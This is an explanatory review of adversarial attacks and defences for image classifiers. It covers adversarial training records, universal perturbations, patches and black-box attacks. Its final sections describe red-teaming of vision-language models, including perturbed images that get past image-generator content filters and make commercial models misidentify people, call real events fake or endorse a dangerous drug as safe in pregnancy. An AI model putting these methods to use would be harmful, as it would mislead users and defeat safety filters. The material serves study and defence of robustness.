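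CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and networks trained adversarially on so few tend to become robust on those images but not on new ones. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures, ease the shortage by generating synthetic images, and they can learn from the same 50,000 images. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while training a smaller vision transformer, a kind of network that compares small patches of an image. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the network scored 56.85% when trained only on real images and 73.56% when trained only on synthetic ones. The best mixture, nine synthetic images for every real one, scored 73.77%.

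Their 74.97% appears to be the highest AutoAttack score for an ordinary network as of early December 2026. It is easy to miss because the newest entries on the RobustBench list date from 2024, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still gives the record as Bartoldson's 74%.

Some published figures are higher, but they're hard to accept as records. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%. MeanSparse adds a component to Bartoldson's network, and according to RobustBench, an attack adapted to this component lowers the score to 73.10%, below the network's score without it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, also added a component to Bartoldson's network and reported 76.4%, but he used only a quarter of the test images and his own testing procedure. His model's predictions also depend on the other images in the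 batch.

Ye and colleagues reported 76.11% in November 2026 for a network that adds random noise to every input. RobustBench excludes randomised defences because adaptive attacks often break them (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*). Ye and colleagues attacked the whole system, averaging gradients over several draws of the noise, but two of their results look suspicious. Without the noise and the filter that follows it, the trained network scores only 37.38%, less than the network they started from. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 lowers accuracy only from 82.31% to 82.22%, which suggests that the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

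### Scaling laws and a plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scale alone could close the remaining gap. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator set-ups of differing quality. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

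loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E depend on the quality of the images, which the researchers measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. The formula also accurately predicted the loss for two sets of images left out of the fit.

According to the fit, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images and got 71.59% instead of 70.69%. A larger run then set the 73.71% record.

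The fitted curve flattens at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the researchers estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The record run took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion. It also covers only WideResNets trained in one way, and a vision transformer or a better training method could follow a different curve.

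A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check, the researchers had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower on these images than on the originals. The researchers classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. Some showed nothing recognisable, but in 39% of the invalid images the attack had produced a picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

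If people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average score on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. Little can be concluded from the match, because there were only three labellers and the human score depends on which images happen to fool one particular network. The score also doesn't measure how robust human vision is, because the attack wasn't aimed at people. Regardless of the match, the invalid images matter because a network that labels them as people do is marked wrong. Bartoldson's network scores 79.49% when they are excluded.

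### Training data since 2025

Wu, Song and colleagues got much of their gain from training longer on the same synthetic images. Their smaller transformer improved from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs (nominal passes through the training set) to 72.52% after 6,000, and their larger one improved from 72.17% after 2,000 to 74.97% after 10,000.

Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model to guide the classifier's training. The model's internal layers compute a description of a picture's content while removing noise from it, and the researchers trained the classifier to give attacked images a similar description. This raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% without synthetic images, but only from 71.31% to 72.03% with 50 million of them, so the benefits of the synthetic images and the guidance seem to overlap somewhat. When the researchers took the description from a classifier trained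 on noisy pictures instead, the score fell below that of a network trained without guidance, so training on noisy pictures isn't enough to produce a helpful description.

They also doubt that realism is the main reason synthetic images help. Networks trained on synthetic images can classify using fewer independent directions in their internal representation, and earlier work had found generated images easier to classify than real ones. This is a conjecture, and Bartoldson's experiments are evidence against it, since better image quality lowered the loss. Both could be right if quality matters up to a point and easy examples also help.

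In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on far larger datasets, of between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks were visible changes, such as coloured masks and altered styles, made without access to the model. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a drop of about 13 points. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted the attacks better than others trained on far more. The larger models also tended to have more training data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The results are of limited relevance to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where the attacks are small and use the network's gradients.

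### Computing time

By Bartoldson's count, a training step that includes a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, and the large synthetic datasets multiply the total again. Wu, Song and colleagues trained their larger transformer on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of 128 Google chips, which processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as it usually does for this dataset, the record run took about 43 hours. A large laboratory can afford that, but CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and larger images would take more compute.

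One-step attacks make training much less compute-intensive, but they risk catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack and abruptly loses its robustness to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a one-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% on a small network, ResNet-18. A well-known one-step method from 2020 scores 43.21% on a similar network. The multi-step method still did slightly better than the safeguarded one, but it takes several times as much compute.

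### Clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but seldom include the accuracy of an undefended network for comparison. In July 2026, Bunzel supplied this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ category average 87.49% clean accuracy, and how much accuracy they lose depends heavily on which undefended network they are compared with.

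| Undefended baseline | Baseline accuracy | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 99.50% | 12.01 |
| Median model | 98.90% | 11.41 |
| Same or similar architecture (96 models) | 96.00% (median) | 7.59 |
| Exactly the same architecture (41 models) | 96.00% (median) | 7.92 |

The WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 has a clean accuracy of 93.25%, which is 6.25 points below the best undefended model and 2.09 points below the closest undefended WideResNet for which Bunzel found a figure. The first gap is more useful for choosing between the best available models, while the second is closer to the effect of adversarial training itself. Even the second may be too low, because the robust network was trained on 50 million synthetic images and the undefended one was not.

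Older models raise the average losses. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models lose an average of 5.85 points compared with the best undefended model. The loss is greater on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes, the average loss is 29.47 points compared with the best model and 17.47 compared with similar architectures.

### Perturbations the network didn't train on

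Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Huang and colleagues list results for networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 scores 69.78% under that attack, while a network of the same architecture trained against ℓ2 perturbations scores 84.97%. An ℓ2 attack can concentrate the change on a few pixels, and the ℓ∞-trained network was not trained on such perturbations.

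Improving robustness under one norm doesn't always improve it under the other. The WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million synthetic images scores 67.31% under the ℓ∞ attack and 70.25% under the ℓ2 attack. The larger network, trained on 50 million images, scores more than three points higher under the ℓ∞ attack but half a point lower under the ℓ2 attack.

MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 defences against nine kinds of attack, including recolouring and elastic distortion, at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that the benchmark's 16 original models did worse than random guessing in their worst cases. This standard is harsh because a single very strong setting can give a model a low score. In his own tests of leading models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below the average across kinds of attack.

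Zimmerli and colleagues found the same narrow robustness with visible changes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric masks. The networks were then robust to masks of new shapes, but masks in new colours still caused errors.

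## One perturbation that fools a classifier on most photographs

With a universal perturbation, an attacker does not need to run PGD on every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one faint pattern and added it to photographs they had not used to compute it. ImageNet networks changed their labels for most of these photographs.

### Adding up small changes

To find a δ that stays within the budget ε and fools the network on a chosen share r of images, the attacker collects a set of sample images and proceeds as follows:

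1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If f(x + δ) already differs from f(x), skip it.
3. Otherwise use DeepFool to find a small extra change v for which f(x + δ + v) ≠ f(x).
4. Replace δ with Π(δ + v), where Π returns the sum to the budget, as in PGD.
5. Go through the images again and again until δ fools the share r of them.

A change made for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm needs several passes. It finds a universal perturbation that stays within the budget and fools enough images, but not necessarily the smallest one. Each time the researchers shuffled the images, they got a different perturbation, and any two of these pointed in nearly unrelated directions (their cosine similarity was at most 0.1).

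### Results on ImageNet

The researchers computed each perturbation from 10,000 sample images, ten from each class, and tested it on 50,000 others. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the fooling rate on the unseen images ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F, a smaller network. These rates were within two percentage points of those on the sample images, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. With only 500 sample images, too few to cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the perturbation for GoogLeNet still fooled the network on more than 30% of the unseen images.

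Later attacks are much stronger. Most drop DeepFool and follow the gradient of the average loss over a mini-batch, with one δ for all the images in it. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DM-UAP, which makes the network harder to fool before each update of δ. It slightly adjusts both the network's weights and the images to increase the network's confidence in its original predictions. A perturbation that still succeeds should also work on new images and other networks. The table compares fooling rates on unseen images at the same budget of 10/255.

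| Network | 2016 method, as published (10,000 images) | 2016 method, re-run (10,000) | 2016 method, re-run (500) | DM-UAP (10,000) | DM-UAP (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 26.7% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 74.8% | 26.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 93.3% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 57.4% | 18.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% |

The re-run fell far short of the published rates on two of the networks even with all 10,000 images, so it probably understates the older method's rates at 500 images too. Still, DM-UAP with 500 images roughly matched or beat what the older method had achieved with 10,000.

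The perturbations also transfer between networks. In the original 2016 experiments, the one computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on at least 53% of images, while the one for GoogLeNet fooled the others on 39% to 46%. Fooling rates have since improved less on other networks than on the network the perturbation was computed for. DM-UAP's perturbation for VGG-19 fools the closely related VGG-16 on 95.5% of images, but it fools GoogLeNet on only 59.9%, up from 53.6% in 2016, and ResNet-152 on 55.8%, down from 58.0%.

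### Two labels and a thousand

A linear classifier shows what a shared perturbation can and can't do. Let the score be w·x + b, with "dog" for positive scores and "cat" for negative ones. Adding δ gives

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ.

The last term doesn't contain x, so every image's score moves by the same amount. In the earlier example, the attacker could lower a dog's score from 1 to −0.93. The same δ lowers a cat's score from −1 to −2.93, so the classifier still labels it a cat, by a wider margin. A perturbation that raised all scores could fool the classifier on cats but not on dogs. So if half of the images are dogs and the classifier labels every image correctly, the fooling rate can't exceed 50%. An attacker with a separate perturbation for each image could lower the dogs' scores and raise the cats', and fool the classifier on both.

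With more labels, this limit almost disappears. If label k has the score w_k·x + b_k, adding the same δ to every image changes that score by w_k·δ, whatever the image. When one label gains enough over the others, almost every image gets that label. With 1,000 equally common labels, the fooling rate would be 99.9%, because only the images that already had that label would keep theirs.

Deep networks aren't linear, but universal perturbations affect them in a similar way. For each class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the wrong label that GoogLeNet gave most often after they added the perturbation. For most classes, it was one of a few dominant labels, even though the algorithm wasn't designed to target them. The researchers guessed that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

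### Why one direction works for so many images

A universal perturbation fools a classifier far more often than random noise of the same length, which indicates that the decision boundaries near different photographs face in related directions. On the network CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255) fooled the network on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length fooled it on 10%. The researchers estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. Their formula multiplies the distance to the nearest boundary by the square root of the number of pixel values, which puts that distance at about 50. A universal perturbation is therefore much longer than a perturbation made for one image needs to be, but much shorter than random noise would need to be.

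To see what the boundaries have in common, the researchers computed the shortest path to the boundary for many images, scaled these vectors to the same length, and measured how many independent directions were needed to describe them. Most of the vectors lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixel values. A random vector of length 2,000 from the 100 most important directions fooled the network on 38% of new images, almost four times the rate for an unrestricted random vector. This supports the idea that the boundaries share directions, and it explains why a few hundred sample images are enough to find them. The remaining gap, from 38% to 85%, comes from choosing the best direction in that space rather than a random one. The same group later argued that the boundaries also have to curve in a consistent way, and that a model with flat boundaries explains the effect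 less well.

The geometric account doesn't explain what the shared directions contain. According to Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey of universal attacks, some of the same researchers had compared a network's response to an image, to a perturbation and to the two together. The image influenced the output more than an ordinary per-sample perturbation did, but a universal perturbation dominated the image, which acted like noise on top of it. When the researchers targeted the label "sea lion", the amplified pattern looked like sea lions to people. On this view, a universal perturbation is a feature in its own right.

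That would explain why the attacker's sample images matter so little. The survey lists a version of the attack that used pictures from a different collection, COCO, and still fooled five ImageNet networks on 77% to 92% of images. The two accounts fit together well, because a feature that the network detects in any photograph is also a direction that moves almost any image across the boundary.

### A shared perturbation never beats separate ones

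An attacker who must use the same δ for every image has fewer options than one who can choose a new δ each time. Let δ* be the most damaging shared perturbation within the budget. For every image xᵢ,

L(xᵢ + δ*, yᵢ) ≤ max L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with the maximum over all δᵢ of size at most ε,

because δ* is one of the perturbations allowed on the right. Averaging over n images gives

max over one δ of (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σ max over δᵢ of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

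Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) proved this inequality and built a defence on it in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. The inequality holds for any loss, including one that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a network's accuracy under the worst shared perturbation is at least as high as its accuracy under the worst separate ones. The dogs and cats above show that the gap can be wide, since the shared vector fools the classifier on half of the images and separate vectors fool it on all of them.

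Protection against per-sample attacks therefore also covers universal perturbations of the same size and norm, as does any guarantee for individual inputs. However, a network that resists every universal perturbation can still be fooled on each image by a perturbation made for that image.

The inequality compares the best possible perturbations, but real attacks find only approximations, so it is a useful check on an evaluation. If a universal perturbation lowers a network's accuracy further than PGD does at the same budget, PGD has missed adversarial examples and the reported robust accuracy is too high.

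It also suggests that a defender who worries only about universal perturbations can aim for less robustness than full adversarial training does, and lose less accuracy on clean images. Most of the specialised defences try to do this.

### Training against universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend VGG-F by training it on universal perturbations. They computed ten and trained the network for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to about half of the images. They then tested the defence adaptively, by computing a new perturbation against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%. A second round with ten new perturbations raised it to 80.0%, and further rounds didn't help. The network had probably become resistant to the particular perturbations it was trained on, while many others could still fool it.

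The perturbations therefore have to change along with the weights, as they do in ordinary adversarial training. This requires a lot of computation, because finding a good universal perturbation takes many steps over many images. Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training keeps a single perturbation throughout and updates it once per mini-batch, together with the weights. This is fast, but Mummadi and colleagues doubted that such slow updates can keep up with the changing network. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues praise the method's speed but give no results for it under an adaptive attack.

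Mummadi and colleagues' own method, shared adversarial training, lies between the per-sample and universal versions. It splits each mini-batch into small groups, which they call heaps, and uses PGD to compute one perturbation per heap. A mini-batch of 64 images in heaps of 16 needs four perturbations. By the argument above, the average worst-case loss can only fall or stay the same when two heaps merge and have to share a perturbation:

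separate perturbations ≥ heaps of 2 ≥ heaps of 4 ≥ … ≥ one perturbation for all images.

Training on larger heaps therefore targets an attack closer to the universal one, and takes about as much computation as PGD training. The researchers also capped the attacker's loss for each image at −ln 0.2, its value when the network gives the correct label a probability of 20%. Without the cap, the attack can raise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong on a few images while leaving it right on the rest.

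The defended networks were tested against new universal perturbations computed by a white-box attacker. To do the same damage as before, the perturbation had to be about three times as large on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and about five times as large for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The perturbations that succeeded were plainly visible. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 5%, but training took 20 times as long as ordinary training, according to the survey.

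Other defences leave the classifier alone and add a component, such as a network that tries to remove the perturbation from the image, or extra classifiers that detect it. Mummadi and colleagues point out that two of these defences assume the attacker doesn't know about the added component. General-purpose methods of cleaning the image have had only partial success. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, DM-UAP had an average fooling rate of 80.1% after JPEG compression. A stronger method, which adds noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model, lowered the rate to 39.7%. Two weaker attacks scored 37.8% under that defence, so much of the remaining 39.7% may come from the cleaning itself, which can change the classifier's label even on an unperturbed image. None of these attacks was designed around the defence, so one that was might do better.

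### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, started from the idea that the perturbation acts as a dominant feature. If that is right, a few neurons should do most of the work when it is present. They measured this with entropy. For one layer of the network, they converted the neurons' activations into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1 and computed

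H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

The entropy H is high when many neurons contribute about equally and low when a few dominate. Perturbed and clean images had similar entropy in the early layers, but perturbed images had clearly lower entropy in the deep layers.

The defence takes a small set of clean images, at most 5% of the training data, and alters each one within the budget to lower the entropy of a late layer. It then trains the network to give the correct label to both the altered and original images. The defender doesn't have to compute universal perturbations or guess which label an attacker will choose. The repair took 19 minutes on average.

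On seven networks, the average success rate of targeted universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy dropped by about two percentage points. Ordinary adversarial training with TRADES reached a similar 2.2%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

These perturbations were made for the original networks, however, so the 2.8% applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the repair. Sun and colleagues also made new perturbations for six repaired networks. These produced the target label on 23.6% of images on average, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%. The average before the repair was 81.3%. The repaired networks gave the correct label to only 48.6% of the perturbed images.

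A further test added a term to the attacker's loss to keep the entropy from falling. The success rate against the repaired ResNet-50 stayed below 1%, but this probably overstates the network's robustness, because the entropy-aware perturbations seem to have been computed on the unrepaired network. Without the extra term, the attack is the standard one, yet its success rate was 0.1% in this test and 11.5% when the researchers ran it directly on the repaired network. An attacker who knows both the new weights and the entropy criterion remains untested.

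### Patches, stickers and stripes

A pattern spread over every pixel suits an attacker who can edit image files. Someone who wants to fool a camera has to put an object in front of it and can't know exactly what else will be in view, so the same pattern has to work in many scenes. The usual solution is an adversarial patch, a small area in which the attacker may choose any colours. If the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

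(1 − m)·x + m·p,

with the same patch p for every image x. The limit is on the patch's area, and the change to any one pixel can be as large as the colour scale allows.

Sun and colleagues tested LaVAN, an attack whose patch covers only 2% of the image, or about 32 by 32 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224. On six undefended networks, the attack produced the chosen label 60.1% of the time on average. Democratic Training reduced this to 1.4%, though the researchers report no results for new patches made against the repaired networks.

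Robustness to small changes in every pixel doesn't guarantee robustness to a patch, which changes a few pixels completely. Defences against patches don't necessarily stop faint perturbations. PatchCleanser masks parts of the image and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which helps little when the perturbation covers the whole image. Two other defences limit the unusually large activations that patches tend to produce. With faint universal perturbations, Sun and colleagues' attack still succeeded 56% of the time against one and 62% against the other.

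A translucent sticker on the camera lens is closer to the original idea, because it adds nearly the same pattern to every picture. Mummadi and colleagues cite a demonstration of such a sticker, and separate work in which a universal perturbation caused a network that labels street scenes to miss nearby pedestrians. Both attacks targeted undefended models.

Some physical patterns need no optimisation. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) described an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. On a regular pattern of stripes or squares, many points look alike, so the system can match the wrong pair. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, a vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance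 to part of the car by enough to trigger automatic braking.

The weakness appeared in both conventional algorithms and AI models, and an ordinary fence can cause it without any attacker, so it has little to do with the shared decision boundaries described above. The team's defences target the matching step. One recognises repeated patterns and stops a conventional algorithm from choosing a wrong match, and another modifies the AI models so that they respond differently to such patterns.

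### Models that read images and text

Recent work on universal perturbations has moved to models that handle images and text together, the simplest of which match photographs with captions. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) added a universal perturbation of up to 12/255 to the image and replaced one word in the text. They computed both changes on a version of the model CLIP and tested them on another model, ALBEF. When ALBEF searched for the photograph that matched a caption, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time. Without the changed word, the rate was 21.2%.

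Most of the transfer thus came from the text. The attack replaced the most important word in each caption. The altered caption may no longer describe its photograph, so some of the "errors" could be reasonable answers. The image perturbation had a modest effect on a third model that writes captions, lowering a standard quality score from 131.4 to 106.6.

Some models accept several images in one question, and an attacker may control only a few of them, such as the advertisements on a web page. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) trained two universal perturbations for this situation on one open model and applied them to two images per question. Such models use attention, a mechanism through which each part of the input draws on the others. One term in the attack's loss rewards perturbations that increase attention from the unaltered images and the text to the altered images. The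 effect resembles a cross-sample attack, except that all the images belong to a single request and the model is supposed to consider them together.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the attack had an average success rate of 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier methods. Any wrong answer counts as a success, so part of the 75.8% is ordinary error if the count includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. It is also uncertain how much the attention term contributes. On one set of questions, the success rate with the term was 73.4%, but Ishmam and colleagues give two different figures for the attack without it, 70.3% and 61.1%.

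The gap between untargeted and targeted attacks is moderate for a classifier with ten labels, but a model that writes free text can go wrong in many ways, very few of which contain the sentence an attacker wants. Liu and Lao (2026) measured untargeted and targeted success on the same answers in *VisInject*. They chose seven target phrases, such as "visit www.example.com", and for each one optimised an image that pushed a group of open models towards the phrase, whatever the question. A ready-made network then turned each image into faint noise of up to 16/255, which they added to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots. Four small models answered 15 harmless questions about each picture with and without the noise, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

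| Outcome | Share of answer pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording clearly different | 66.4% |
| Content substantially or completely different, according to an AI judge | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the target's content | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Target phrase word for word, or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

If every changed answer counted as a success, this attack's success rate would be 66%, but it almost never delivered its message. Even the count of 50 is generous, because it includes loose associations such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the target was a claim about a rigged election. In the clearest success, a model asked to extract the text from a screenshot of computer code instead described a web browser and included the attacker's address. When the target was "tell me your card number" and the image was a scanned bill, the answer included an invented account number field. Liu and Lao suggest that the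 noise works only on pictures for which something like the target would already be a plausible answer.

The averages combine very different results. Three of the four models changed their wording in 99% to 100% of cases, but BLIP-2 didn't change any of its 2,205 answers, even though it was among the models the attack was optimised against. BLIP-2 shrinks the picture to half its width and height and then compresses it into 32 units before passing it to its language model, which may remove the noise. The second network may also have lost the part of the signal meant for BLIP-2. Giving BLIP-2 the optimised image directly would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't run that test.

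The second network probably also explains some of the failure to deliver the phrases, since it conveys an image's general subject better than exact words. The low rate is therefore specific to this attack, and others could succeed more often. Liu and Lao cite earlier work on "image hijacks", images optimised to produce a chosen behaviour, which reported success rates of at least 80% against the open model LLaVA.

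## Perturbed images against commercial vision-language models

The attacks described so far mostly relied on the target network's gradients. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, so outsiders have to use black-box attacks. These attacks either reuse a perturbation made on another model or build one from the target's outputs for many slightly different inputs.

### Transfer attacks

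In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or another white-box attack on a substitute, a model whose weights they have, and sends the finished image to the target. Each attempt takes one query. The attack can work because adversarial examples made on one model often fool others.

Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) attacked several substitute models at once by summing their losses. The target network gave the chosen label to 63.6% of the altered CIFAR-10 images but only 3.4% of the altered ImageNet photographs.

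The substitute model also has to resemble the target model. Untargeted examples succeeded against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network 10.1% of the time when they were made on ordinary networks and 40.7% of the time when they were made on other adversarially trained networks. This fits the idea that ordinary networks share non-robust features, which adversarial training trains a network not to use.

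### Query attacks

If the target returns a probability for each label, an attacker can estimate the gradient by moving each pixel value slightly up and then slightly down. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes about 300,000 queries. Later attacks reduced the number of queries by changing many values at once in random directions.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradients. For an ℓ∞ budget, their attack works as follows:

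1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour channel by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set each colour channel inside it to ε above or ε below the original, again at random.
3. Query the target and keep the change if it reduces the margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest other score.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the margin is negative.

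Squares work well because the first layer of many image networks applies filters to small square patches. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains more complete patches than any other shape, so it can change the filters' outputs more. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the attack never failed and took a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. With scattered pixels instead of squares, the mean was 339. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

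Square Attack is also useful for testing defences, because obfuscated gradients don't affect it. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts reduced the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

Many services return only a label, so an attacker can't see that a change to an image has lowered the score for "dog" from 90% to 88%. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label. It starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step and then a small step closer, keeping a step only if the label is still wrong. The image ends up just across the decision boundary from the original.

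On ResNet-50, the resulting perturbations were smaller than those of the gradient-based Carlini and Wagner attack and slightly larger than those of DeepFool, which also uses gradients. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities. The random walk needs many queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needed significantly fewer by using labels near the boundary to estimate the gradient's direction there.

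### Ordinary PGD against six commercial systems

A vision-language model answers questions about images in ordinary text. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked such models with a plain transfer attack. Their substitutes were public CLIP models, which turn images and captions into vectors and give an image and its caption similar ones. The attacker chooses a source image x, which people will see, and a target t, which the model should perceive. With k CLIP encoders f₁, …, f_k, the problem is to

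maximise Sim(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t)) + … + Sim(f_k(x + δ), f_k(t)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where Sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The target can be a picture or a phrase. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem with 15,000 steps of PGD, usually with a budget of 8/255, and applied random image transformations along the way to improve transfer. They used no new attack algorithm because they wanted to know how little skill an attacker needs.

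The tests covered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.2, along with some related image generators. The four types of task were making false claims about events or safety, misidentifying people, getting past content filters and recommending the wrong product. The table shows the tests with enough attempts to give a meaningful rate.

| Test | Systems | Attempts per system | Success rate |
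|---|---|---|---|
| The system calls a real historical event fake | 6 | 40 (8 photographs, 5 times each) | 37.5% to 100% |
| The system names the person the attacker chose | 4 | 90 | 22.2% to 54.4% |
| The system fails to name the person shown | 4 | 90 | 84.4% to 95.6% |

In the content-filter tests, three image generators refused every request with the original images but accepted 87% of 500 requests with altered ones. In the study's headline range of 22% to 100%, the low figure is the lowest rate for naming a chosen person, and the high figure comes from one group of 50 filter requests.

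The 90 attempts to misidentify people are the most informative because they cover every pairing of ten public figures, which leaves little room for choosing easy cases. Claude and GPT are missing from this test because they declined to identify people. Almost no attempt produced the chosen name at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and 16/255 worked much better than 8/255.

The results for historical photographs are harder to interpret. The researchers perturbed each one towards the phrase "fake news" and asked the models whether the event was real. Grok called it fake in 97.5% of answers and Claude in 37.5%. But the photographs had been altered, and ChatGPT cited an altered appearance as its reason for calling one fake. In a separate comparison, the models could identify the perturbed version of an image by its visible noise. Some of the apparent successes may therefore come from models detecting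 the alteration and wrongly concluding that the event was fake. A control with equally strong perturbations towards an unrelated phrase would show how many.

The product tests are demonstrations on single examples. All the models chose a $440 watch over a $50 one, but they all switched to the $50 watch after the researchers perturbed its picture towards a Rolex. After the researchers perturbed a picture of a candy watch towards an Apple Watch, ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, recommended the candy watch from a page of search results.

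### How an honest answer can mislead

Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a photograph of its package so that models would identify it as a prenatal supplement, then asked whether the product was safe during pregnancy. Five of the six models answered yes every time. That answer would have been correct for the supplement, but a user looking at the photograph would still see Roaccutane and have no way of knowing that the model had misidentified it.

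Training a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this attack, because the attack doesn't require the model to lie or break a rule. The attack is more useful to an attacker when people trust the model. Zhang and colleagues call it "authority laundering" because a false claim gains credibility by coming from a trusted system.

To work out what such an attack can achieve, they imagine an attacker who can show the user one picture and the model another. The attacker can show the user a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, show the model a portrait of a real billionaire, and ask "who is it?" The model correctly names the man in the portrait, and the user takes this as the name of the man who died. The attacker still can't make a model with access to current news say that a living celebrity has died, since no picture would make that an honest answer.

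This also helps to explain why the attack transfers so much better than Liu and Lao's, which almost never delivered its target phrase. To make a model output an exact sentence, an attacker has to control its wording. This attack only has to make the model mistake one subject for another, and separately trained models seem to represent image subjects in similar ways. When the researchers optimised random noise towards a phrase about a man smoking, a recognisable smoking figure appeared. Perturbations that contain traces of the target should work on many models.

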